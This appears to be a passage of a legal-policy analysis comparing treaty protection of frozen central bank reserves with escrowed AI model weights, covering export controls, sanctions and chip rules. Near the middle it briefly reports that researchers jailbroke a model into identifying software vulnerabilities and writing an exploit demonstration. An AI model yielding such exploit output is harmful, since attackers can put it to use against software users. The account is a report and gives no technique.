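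The bank filed a second case on 22 May 2026, against the EU regulation that set up the loan to Ukraine. According to Interfax's *Central Bank of Russia challenges in EU court regulation allowing regulator's assets* (2026), the bank objects that the regulation could be read as allowing the EU to use the bank's assets to repay the loan. Politis' *Russia's Central Bank Files Second Challenge at EU Court Over Frozen Assets* explains that Ukraine must repay only after it receives reparations from Russia, and that the EU has reserved a right to use the frozen assets for the debt. The immunity argument may be stronger in this case, because spending the reserves would be much harder to defend than freezing them.

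A third case followed on 15 September. The bank is challenging part of a July 2026 regulation that restricts recognition of Russian court decisions, as the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026). All three cases appear to be pending.

### The €200 billion judgment in Moscow

The bank wants to enforce a decision of the Moscow Arbitration Court, which is a state commercial court despite its name. The bank had sued Euroclear there for losses caused by the freeze, and the court closed the hearings at the bank's request. It awarded the bank almost €200 billion on 15 May 2026 and ordered immediate enforcement eleven days later. Euroclear lost an appeal, and a higher court in Moscow rejected its further appeal on 22 October, according to Kommersant's *Суд отклонил жалобу Euroclear на взыскание €200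 млрд по иску ЦБ* (2026).

The judgment does not release the reserves, because the December 2025 regulation forbids Euroclear to hand them over and bars EU courts from enforcing the judgment. Lawyers quoted by The Moscow Times (2026) named China, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan as places where the central bank could pursue Euroclear's property. Euroclear cannot claim state immunity there because it is a company. But anything the central bank collected would be compensation from Euroclear, and the reserves in Belgium would remain frozen.

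## Treaties that protect property from the host government as well as its courts

Spain's 2015 immunity law restrains the government as well as the courts when property belongs to an international organisation. Article 34 of the law (BOE, Spain's official gazette, *Ley Orgánica 16/2015, de 27 de octubre, sobre privilegios e inmunidades*, 2015) forbids searches, requisition, confiscation, expropriation and any other coercive measure, whether executive, administrative, judicial or legislative. A foreign central bank's property is covered only by Article 20, which bars Spanish courts from acting against it without the foreign state's consent.

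Article 45 uses the wider wording again for diplomatic conferences. When Spain hosts one and no special agreement applies, the article protects visiting delegations' archives and documents from the same four kinds of measure, starting ten days before the conference and ending five days after it. These papers therefore have wider protection than the reserves the same countries hold in Spanish banks.

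So lawmakers know how to restrain a finance ministry when they want to. Most of the wording they use comes from treaties about international organisations.

### Which branches each treaty binds

Spain's four-branch wording closely follows section 3 of the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations. That section makes the UN's property immune from search, requisition, confiscation, expropriation and "any other form of interference, whether by executive, administrative, judicial or legislative action". The word "interference" matters for freezes because a ministry can hardly deny that freezing an account interferes with it, even if the ministry can say it has taken nothing. New organisations have often borrowed from this convention and its 1947 counterpart for the UN's specialised agencies when negotiating with host states, according to UIA's *Convention on Privileges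 and Immunities of Specialized Agencies* (1988).

The International Monetary Fund's founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement, protects the Fund from courts and from governments in separate sections. Section 3 of Article IX gives the Fund immunity from judicial process. Section 4 protects its property from confiscation, expropriation and "any other form of seizure by executive or legislative action". Section 6 also frees that property from "restrictions, regulations, controls, and moratoria of any nature", as far as the Fund's work requires. A government would therefore gain much less by arguing that a freeze is not a seizure because the owner keeps title.

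The oldest of these texts is the charter of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel. Article 10 of the *Constituent Charter of the Bank for International Settlements* (1930) forbids expropriation, requisition, seizure, confiscation, bans or limits on moving gold or currency across the border, and "any other similar measures". The article names no branch of government, but courts do not normally requisition property or ban gold exports, so it must cover governments and legislatures. It applies "in time of peace and in time of war" and protects customers' deposits as well as the bank's own assets. The list doesn't include freezes, but an order not to pay a depositor abroad is close to a restriction on exporting currency.

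The bank's later agreements with host states are more explicit. The French text of its 1987 headquarters agreement with Switzerland protects deposits from "blocage" (blocking). But the agreement lists blocking as an example of a measure of execution, in an article about immunity from jurisdiction and execution, so a Swiss ministry could argue that the article covers only steps to enforce a claim.

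That argument would fail under the 1998 agreement with China, which covers the BIS's office in Hong Kong. The agreement makes deposits with the BIS immune from any "freeze or any other form of seizure by executive, judicial or legislative action". The same article protects the bank's own property only from "compulsory execution", so customers' money has the clearer protection. The BIS's 2021 *Host Country Agreement* with Britain applies the wording about freezes to both the bank's property and claims against the bank.

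Two other arrangements protect physical things rather than money. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium at a plant in eastern Kazakhstan, for member states that cannot buy reactor fuel on the market. Kazakhstan agreed in 2015 to host it. The agency's general agreement on privileges, which Kazakhstan has joined, protects IAEA property from the same four kinds of measure as UN property.

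Under a 2017 agreement with Luxembourg, Estonia keeps backup copies of important government databases at a data centre there, an arrangement known as a data embassy. The premises are inviolable, so Luxembourg's officials need Estonia's permission to enter. This kind of protection suits physical servers but would do little for a bank deposit, because a ministry can freeze an entry in a custodian's books without entering the building.

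| | Branches bound | What it protects | Who settles disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS charter (1930) | None named, but most of the listed measures are ones that governments take | The bank's assets and its customers' deposits, including the movement of gold and currency | An international arbitral tribunal |
| IMF Articles of Agreement (1944) | Courts, executive and legislature | The Fund's property, and its use as far as the Fund's work requires | The Fund's Executive Board, then its Board of Governors |
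| UN privileges convention (1946) | Executive, administrative, judicial and legislative | The UN's property, transfers of its funds, and its official imports and exports | The International Court of Justice |
| IAEA privileges agreement (1959) | Executive, administrative, judicial and legislative | The agency's property, including the uranium in Kazakhstan | The International Court of Justice |

A central bank that relies on customary immunity often has no court or tribunal that must hear its complaint against the host government. These treaties provide one, but mainly for the international organisation they cover. Article 11 of the BIS charter covers disputes "between the Swiss Government and the Bank". If Switzerland confiscated a foreign central bank's deposit at the BIS, that article would let the BIS go to arbitration, but the depositor would have to persuade it to do so.

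A treaty can also prevent a government from justifying a freeze as a countermeasure. In 1930 the governments that set up the BIS signed an agreement with Germany that ruled out "reprisals", roughly the older name for countermeasures, against the bank or its deposits. Even without such a clause, a countermeasure excuses a breach only towards the state that did wrong. If Switzerland froze a Russian deposit at the BIS, it might be able to justify the freeze to Russia, but it would still have to answer to the BIS and to the other governments that it had promised to leave the bank alone.

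### Holding property, moving it and using it

A promise not to seize property is worth less if the owner also needs permission to use it. Under Article 6 of the British agreement with the BIS, the British government may not freeze a claim against the bank. But Article 11 makes the bank's freedom to do business with any financial institution "subject to compliance with any sanctions administered or enforced by the UK".

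Suppose Britain bans financial services to a foreign central bank that has a deposit with the BIS. Article 6 stops the government from freezing the deposit. But insofar as the BIS relies on its freedom to do business under Article 11, it must comply with the ban. If that prevents it from carrying out the central bank's payments, the central bank is hardly better off than if the government had frozen its deposit. The agreement with China has no such exception and gives the BIS an "unrestricted right" to deal with financial institutions outside Hong Kong.

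Article 8 of the British agreement is more generous, letting the bank import and export "all kinds of data or data media" for its official work without any restriction. The drafters probably had statistics and computer files in mind, but a similar clause could matter to anyone who wanted to move an escrowed AI model out of a host state.

Moving the fuel bank's uranium is a particular problem because Kazakhstan is landlocked. To supply a reactor operator elsewhere, the IAEA has to take the uranium across another country, and Kazakhstan's promises do not bind its neighbours. The agency therefore made a separate agreement with Russia in 2015 on carrying the uranium across Russian territory.

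The governments behind the BIS addressed a similar problem with assets held outside Basel in a 1936 protocol, in which they conceded that the 1930 texts expressed their intentions only imperfectly. The protocol extends the bank's protection to assets that any other institution holds on the bank's instructions, in its name and for its account. Sixteen governments, not including the United States, originally signed it, and the BIS reports that many more have joined since.

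That matters because dollars ultimately depend on American banks. Suppose the central bank with $2 billion in New York moves $500 million of it to a dollar account at the BIS in Basel. Switzerland has promised not to confiscate that deposit, but the BIS must keep the dollars somewhere and may place them with a bank in New York. If OFAC then issued an order with the same wording as its ban on Russia's central bank, the New York bank could not take part in any transaction involving the depositor. The BIS might then be unable to pay in dollars, even if it were willing to. The depositor would be better protected from Switzerland, but it would have to take another currency to avoid the United States.

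### The BIS and Russia in March 2022

On 10 March 2022, the BIS announced that it had itself suspended the Russian central bank's access to "all BIS services, meetings and other BIS activities", according to Euronews' *BIS suspends Russia central bank from all services* (2022). A spokeswoman said the BIS was following international sanctions against the bank "as applicable" and would not help anyone circumvent them, according to Al Arabiya's *Bank for International Settlements suspends Bank of Russia* (2022).

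Switzerland did not ban transactions with Russia's reserves until 25 March, fifteen days later, according to SECO's *CHF 7.4 billion of Russian central bank assets held in Switzerland*, a statement from the Swiss economic affairs agency. The phrase "as applicable" leaves open which country's sanctions the BIS thought it had to obey. It may have considered itself free to ignore all of them and suspended Russia anyway. It may also have had little practical choice, since it invests and makes payments through markets in countries that had already imposed bans.

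The BIS is also unlikely to take Russia's side against those countries. Its founders in 1930 were the central banks of Belgium, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan, together with an American banking group. All seven countries sanctioned Russia in 2022. When a member of the British Parliament asked what the government had done to stop Russia from making payments through the BIS, the Treasury replied that the Bank of England had "engaged with" the BIS (Parallel Parliament's *Question to the HM Treasury*). The reply shows that the two institutions were in contact, but not that the Bank of England applied pressure.

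The amount of money Russia lost access to at the BIS in Basel is unknown and may be zero. The Russian central bank's statements suggested it might keep some reserves at the BIS or the IMF, but Central Banking's *Some Eurosystem central banks hold Bank of Russia assets, ECB says* could not confirm in February 2022 that the bank had deposits at either.

Switzerland did not have to impose a freeze on the BIS, so the episode did not test whether Article 10 prevents one. It did expose a weakness in the design, since the protection belongs to the custodian, which may decide not to use it. Under the Chinese and British agreements, the BIS can even consent to a government's freeze of a customer's claim.

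In August 2021, after the Taliban took Kabul, the IMF suspended Afghanistan's access to the Fund's resources because its members had not agreed on whether to recognise the new government. No host state had to interfere with the Fund's property to block that access. Even when a custodian has strong immunity from governments, depositors still rely on the people who run it, and at international organisations those people usually answer to governments.

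### Iran's treaty and the American blocking order

Iran could challenge American sanctions under an ordinary commercial treaty, the Treaty of Amity that the two countries signed in 1955, when they were allies. The treaty promised fair treatment of each other's companies and freedom of commerce between their territories, but it contained nothing like the UN's immunity clause.

The dispute began with the 1983 bombing of a US Marine barracks in Beirut, which killed 241 American service members. Victims and their families sued Iran for supporting Hezbollah, which carried out the attack. Iran refused to appear, and a court awarded them nearly $2.7 billion, according to Public International Law & Policy Group's *Case Study of Certain Iranian Assets (Iran v. USA)* (2023). They could not find enough Iranian property to collect the award. Then, in 2010, OFAC identified about $1.75 billion in bond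 proceeds that Citibank was holding in New York for Bank Markazi, Iran's central bank.

Even after President Obama's February 2012 blocking order, it was uncertain whether the victims could collect from the central bank. Congress therefore passed a law that year that applied only to the assets in this lawsuit, which it identified by docket number. The trial court then awarded the money to the victims.

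Bank Markazi argued on appeal that the new law violated the Treaty of Amity. The Second Circuit ruled that the law had superseded the treaty. In the United States, a statute and a treaty of this kind have equal rank, so if judges cannot reconcile the two, they apply the later one. In *Bank Markazi v. Peterson*, decided in April 2016, the Supreme Court considered only whether Congress had usurped the judges' role by deciding a particular case for them, and held that it had not. The victims received the money that year.

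Iran sued the United States at the ICJ in June 2016 in *Certain Iranian Assets*. International law does not let a state use its own legislation to justify breaking a treaty, so an American statute cannot excuse the United States there. But the ICJ could hear only claims under the Treaty of Amity. In February 2019 it ruled that it had no jurisdiction over Iran's complaint that American courts had violated sovereign immunity, because the treaty did not include the customary rules on immunity.

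Bank Markazi's other claims failed in the ICJ's final judgment of 30 March 2023. The treaty protected "companies", and the judges decided that Bank Markazi was not acting as one when it bought the bonds. It had bought them as part of its work as a central bank, which the judges regarded as a sovereign function. The more the purchases looked like ordinary central banking, the weaker Iran's case under the treaty became, even though the same evidence strengthened its case for immunity, which the ICJ could not consider.

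The ICJ held that the blocking order itself violated the treaty's protections for other Iranian companies. Obama's order blocked all property of every Iranian financial institution, which the court found unreasonable because it went much too far for the order's stated purpose. The court held that the order also violated the treaty's promise of freedom of commerce. The treaty allowed measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests, but the judges did not accept that the United States had shown the order to be necessary.

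This case is better evidence that a treaty can restrain a freeze than anything in the BIS's history, because an international court applied a treaty to a sanctions order. Iran won only a modest remedy, however. The ICJ ordered the United States to pay compensation and gave the two countries two years to agree on an amount. It did not order the United States to stop the violations, because the treaty had ended by then.

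The security exceptions in the BIS agreements give a host state more freedom to act than the one in the Treaty of Amity. The British agreement preserves the right to apply "all appropriate safeguards" for national security, and the Swiss agreement has a similar clause. The Treaty of Amity requires a measure to be necessary, which is harder to show than that it is appropriate. Britain must contact the BIS immediately about measures to protect the bank's interests, and Switzerland must do so as quickly as circumstances allow, but neither clause requires the bank's consent.

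### How treaty protection ends

The simplest way for a host state to end its obligations under a treaty is to give notice of termination. The United States gave notice in October 2018 that it was ending the Treaty of Amity with Iran, and the treaty ended a year later. Iran's case survived because Iran had filed it while the treaty was in force.

Switzerland can end its 1987 agreement with the BIS on two years' notice. A central bank could move its deposits in that time, unless someone had already frozen them. But Article 30 of the agreement preserves the earlier protection under the 1930 charter and the 1936 protocol. The charter is harder to undo because Switzerland promised, in the *Convention respecting the Bank for International Settlements* (1930), not to repeal, amend or add to it without the consent of the other signatories (Belgium, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan).

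The UN convention gives member states no right to withdraw, and it binds each state that has joined it for as long as that state remains in the UN, unless the members replace the convention. An IMF member, however, can leave at any time by written notice, which takes effect when the Fund receives it.

A legislature can also override a treaty without withdrawing from it, as Congress did in Bank Markazi's case. If the host state's constitution ranks treaties above statutes, a depositor can ask a local judge to ignore the later law. In the United States, where it does not, the depositor probably has to look for an international court with jurisdiction, which may order compensation years after the money has gone.

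In the United States, the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 protects organisations that the president designates by executive order. The president can later limit their immunities or revoke the designation without Congress. The Act gives a designated organisation the same immunity from lawsuits as a foreign government and makes its property immune from search and confiscation, but it does not mention freezes. An organisation that also has a treaty with the United States, as the UN and the IMF do, would keep its treaty rights if it lost its designation.

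Finally, a country that never signed the treaty can put pressure on the custodian's suppliers. In February 2025 the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. The court sits in The Hague under an agreement with the Netherlands that protects its premises and property from the Dutch authorities. The sanctions prohibited Americans from providing services to Khan, and the court depended on American companies for some of its software. None of this required anyone to enter the building. The Netherlands could keep the agreement in full and still be unable to make an American supplier serve Khan.

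## Government powers that can cut off access to model weights

A government can keep a foreign state from using an AI model by controlling the weights, the chips needed to run them, or access to a copy that someone else is running. The foreign state needs both the weights and the chips to run its own copy, but only access to use someone else's over the internet. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted access by ordering the AI company Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Anthropic switched both off for everyone. No judge had approved the order, so a law protecting the models from court seizure would not have blocked it.

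### The letter of 12 June 2026

Three days earlier, Anthropic had released one of the models, Fable 5, to the public. The other, Mythos 5, was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

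Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the two models, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg News' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He did not formally order a shutdown. Re-export means sending American goods or technology from one foreign country to another. The requirement also covered "deemed exports", which are releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States. It therefore applied to foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in America.

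Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers that evening but left its older models online.

Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter because Commerce uses it to inform a single company privately that it now needs a licence. Commerce had fairly regularly sent such letters to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but this one was unprecedented in its breadth, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

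Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick relied on. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The second ground fits the letter badly, because the regulation concerns particular countries and the letter covered every foreign national, including Canadians and Britons.

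### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He gave no details. Officials told Anthropic orally that they had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

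David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described the jailbreak as far more serious than Anthropic did. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises his account, in which officials first asked the company to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused.

Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. It had tested the safeguards with the US and British governments before the release, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had approved the launch. Anthropic also argued that no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set by statute.

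Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that every model the company tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. This is good evidence that the reported technique gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, although it came from the company with the most to lose. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic's position. Officials may reasonably have feared that somebody would soon find a worse jailbreak, which the tests could not rule out.

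Some observers suspected that the letter had another motive, an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the US government. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that in February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using them. Whether or not that dispute influenced the letter, a foreign government that depends on an American model could lose access over a dispute it has no part in.

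### How Commerce lifted the controls

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of both those partners and Anthropic. More than a hundred companies and some government agencies benefited, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026). Anthropic described the organisations that regained access as American.

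Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. When Anthropic announced this, it was still working with the government to widen access to Mythos 5 for other partners, including foreign ones.

To end the controls, Anthropic trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests, to block the reported technique. The classifier blocked it in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Commerce set no criteria for restoring it and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Spencer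 Fane had represented a customer that sued over the controls, but it is right that these safeguards are missing.

Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office. In July, a House committee asked him whether the government could make the next AI developer cooperate with its voluntary testing scheme. He replied that companies now knew his office had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models (S&P Global, 2026).

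### Why no court order was needed

Congress gave Commerce the power to require export licences and freed it from most of the usual checks. With two exceptions, the U.S. Code's *§ 4821. Administrative procedure* excludes decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the main provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act. Those provisions normally require agencies to invite public comment on new rules and let people challenge agency decisions in court. Commerce therefore didn't have to hear from Anthropic first or persuade a judge. Kessler said Commerce didn't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments either, although they review ordinary licence applications.

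Only very narrow judicial review remains. The leading example is the D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022). The Commerce Department had put a company with a spinning mill in Xinjiang on a list of foreign businesses that generally may not receive American exports, over alleged forced labour. The company challenged the listing, pointing out that the section creating the list mentions threats such as terrorism and weapons proliferation, but not human rights abuses.

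The judges explained that, without ordinary review, a challenger must show that the agency acted "ultra vires", or beyond its legal powers. This requires a plain violation of a clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute, not just an ordinary misreading. Courts also defer to the executive on foreign affairs and national security. The judges held that the company was unlikely to meet this test because another section lets Commerce take any other lawful action needed to carry out the Act. The company had remained on the list for the two years between its listing and the ruling.

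Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued over the June letter on 23 June, arguing that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the government had exceeded its powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). A state with a contractual right to escrowed weights would be in much the same position, since its contract would bind the developer and the custodian but not the US government. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by its law firm, Spencer Fane. It is therefore unknown whether the order would have survived the lawsuit.

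A future challenger might do better by attacking the procedure. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires before Commerce identifies an emerging technology. If he skipped a mandatory step, that would be closer to the kind of error the D.C. Circuit's test covers than a dispute over what "export" means. But winning on this ground might only lead Commerce to reissue the order with the proper notices.

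### Is using a model the same as exporting it?

A person who sends a question to Fable 5 receives an answer, but the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. It is therefore doubtful that Commerce has the authority to treat this use as an export.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Commerce probably may not use export controls to block remote access to a model, at least for users inside the United States. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. Mayer Brown cites three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that Commerce does not already have that power.

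The government can reply that rivals with access to a model can copy part of it through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. But Commerce's rules on ordinary software weaken this argument. Giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that runs on a computer does not count as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

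Rozenshtein thinks Commerce could make a better case for controlling particular answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, because the regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items. That argument would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably block those answers, and the two sides disputed whether they could.

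None of these objections would help a state that expected to receive the weights themselves. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls, since they are the actual technology. Sending the file from California to Brasília is an export on any reading. Keeping the escrowed copy outside the United States does not avoid the problem, because American export law also claims authority over American technology already abroad. A foreign custodian could ignore a US licence requirement, but it would risk penalties in America if it did business there.

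### General export controls on weights

For a few months in 2025, Commerce seemed likely to control weights through a published rule. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule that January, just before leaving office. It introduced worldwide licence requirements for advanced chips and controls on the weights of closed models (those whose weights are not published) trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The rule took effect on 13 January, and companies generally had until 15 May to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

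The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026 it formally repealed most of the rule, including 4E091, the control list entry for model weights.

The repeal removed the separate entry for weights from the export control list, but it also made restrictions harder for an escrow to plan for. Under the 2025 rule, exporters could see in advance which weights needed a licence, so a custodian could have applied before accepting a deposit. Now Commerce can impose the same requirement on one named model within an afternoon, and a developer that deposits weights today cannot get a licence in advance for a restriction that does not yet exist.

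### Blocking orders and the exemption for information

The Treasury could also freeze an escrowed copy under IEEPA, the statute it used against Russia's reserves. IEEPA covers only property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, so it might not initially cover an American company's weights in an American data centre. But if the company promised the escrowed copy to a foreign state, the promise could give that state an interest and bring the weights under IEEPA, because the Treasury's definition of property includes contingent interests.

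A blocking order would bind everyone under American jurisdiction, including the custodian, the developer and any cloud company that could run the model. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, according to Harvard Law Review.

However, IEEPA has an exemption for information, which does not cover bank deposits. The Berman Amendment bars the president from using the Act to restrict the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format. The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs, CD-ROMs and artworks. In 2020 two federal judges temporarily blocked President Trump's IEEPA restrictions on the video app TikTok, partly because they thought the restrictions probably violated the amendment.

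Weights are a file of numbers, so they are literally information. According to Harvard Law Review, Fable and its answers are both arguably informational materials, and Legion made that argument in its lawsuit. The Treasury applies the exemption only to material that already exists. This favours an escrowed file over remote access, because a model's answers do not exist until someone asks for them.

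The opposing argument is that everything on the statute's list carries content for people to read, watch or hear, whereas people use weights to operate a machine and learn little by reading them. Congress also withheld the exemption from some items under export controls, including controls against terrorism and weapons proliferation, so Commerce might be able to remove the protection by restricting the model first. The TikTok rulings help only a little, because they concerned the videos and messages that people shared through the app. A court would therefore probably hesitate to extend the exemption to the weights of a model that can write cyberattacks.

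Even if a court did extend the IEEPA exemption, the beneficiary might still not get the file, because the exemption limits only what the president does under IEEPA and Commerce acts under a different statute. Commerce's regulations have their own exception for published software, which Anthropic could plausibly have claimed for Fable 5, according to Harvard Law Review. But developers normally put weights in escrow to keep them secret, so they could not say they had published them.

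### Controls on the chips

A state that has received the weights still needs computing power to use them. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has restricted who can obtain that computing power, including by renting it abroad.

Until then, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could often use them in another country's data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded in 2009 that supplying computing power over the internet was not an export. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the new rule narrows this position, without entirely reversing it, by attaching the licence requirement to the chips.

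Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Data centres that share work through a network count together.

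The rule also applies if a chip's use changes after delivery. Data centres that already supplied such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Recommendation systems run by online shops and social media companies are exempt.

A separate part of the rule affects countries that are not under an embargo. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau considers the risk of diversion higher than normal, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the necessary reports are made, so a government in one of these countries could most easily find chips in an American company's data centre. That company would have to obey any later order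 from Washington.

Chip controls work more slowly than a letter to a developer. Running one copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and a country may already have enough for its most important uses. But it would probably need many more to serve a whole civil service, and chips wear out. American officials may also try to restrict chips they have already allowed to be exported. In May 2026, they issued guidance that, "until further notice", did not require legitimate data centre operators to stop using their chips, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

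### European and Chinese powers

A custodian outside the United States is subject to another government's powers as well as American ones. Under the EU's 2021 Dual-Use Regulation, exporters need authorisation for any goods, software or technology on the EU's list of items with both civilian and military uses. A national authority can also require authorisation for an unlisted item by notifying the exporter, for example because the item may contribute to weapons of mass destruction or to military use in a country under an arms embargo. Member states can add their own controls on public security or human rights grounds. Export includes sending software or technology out of the EU electronically, so an official in Brussels could stop a Belgian custodian from transmitting a model without needing physical access to the server.

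An EU asset freeze instead begins when the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states, puts a person or organisation on a sanctions list. Everyone under EU jurisdiction must then freeze the listed party's "economic resources" and withhold new ones from it. The term includes intangible assets that someone could use to obtain money, goods or services. Valuable model weights seem to fit that definition, so a custodian probably could not release them to a listed ministry or state company.

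China's Export Control Law of 2020 gives officials powers much like those behind the June letter. They can notify an exporter that an unlisted item needs a licence because it may endanger national security, or impose temporary controls on unlisted goods, technologies and services for up to two years. China has already used a separate list of technologies to restrict exports of one kind of AI software. In August 2020, while the United States was pressing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business, China added personalised recommendation technology to that list. The owner then needed the government's permission to export the algorithm.

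Governments also trade export controls for unrelated concessions. In late 2025 China agreed to suspend new controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, in return for a one-year suspension of an American rule on companies' affiliates, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS issues one year suspension of Affiliates Rule expansion* (2025). Access to a model's weights could be traded in a similar bargain.

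| Power | What triggers it | Who must obey | What it can cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| US "is informed" letter | Commerce finds a security risk | The company that receives it | Weights, and access if using a model counts as an export |
| US blocking order | A declared emergency and a foreign interest in the property | Everyone under US jurisdiction | Weights, access and computing power, unless the exemption for information applies |
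| US chip rule | The chips' destination, or the customers they will serve | Anyone who exports or transfers the chips | Computing power |
| EU dual-use controls | The EU's list, a national control or a notice from a national authority | The exporter | Weights |
| EU asset freeze | The Council lists the recipient | Everyone under EU jurisdiction | Weights, if they are an economic resource |
| China's Export Control Law | A control list, a temporary control or a notice from the authorities | The exporter | Weights |

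### One release, three ways to stop it

Suppose an American developer leaves a copy of its model weights with a custodian in Brussels. The custodian has promised to send the copy to Brazil's government if the developer ends remote access without good reason. The developer then ends access without good reason, and Brazil asks for the copy.

Commerce could require a licence for the re-export from Belgium to Brazil, and the Belgian authorities could require their own. If neither did and the file arrived, Brazil would need chips to run the model. Without enough of its own, it would have to either wait for an American licence to import more or rent them from an American company.

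The custodian could instead run the model in Brussels and let Brazilian officials use it over the internet. The weights would stay where they were, and Brazil would need no chips of its own. Under Commerce's older opinions, this would not be an export. But Anthropic's foreign customers also used a model remotely, and they lost access in June 2026 despite those opinions.

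## What a legal shield for escrowed weights would and would not stop

The Brussels custodian's contract requires it to send the copy to Brazil, but officials in Belgium, the EU and the United States can forbid the transfer. A statute modelled on central bank immunity would not stop them. Stopping them would require their governments to promise in a treaty to allow the release.

### What published proposals offer

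*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) advises countries without a leading AI developer to negotiate for access as they would for energy supplies. It recommends that they ask for published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, exemptions for allies, and remedies if access ends. As a fallback, it recommends that they store an open-weight model at home, with enough computing power to run it.

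Falling back on an open-weight model needs no escrow, because anyone can download the weights, but the model may be weaker. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes tested the open-weight model Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in V8, a widely used browser component. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, while the most capable closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Woodward and Rogoyski note that such gaps can narrow quickly. Still, a country that wants the best model usually has to get it from a company that keeps its weights secret.

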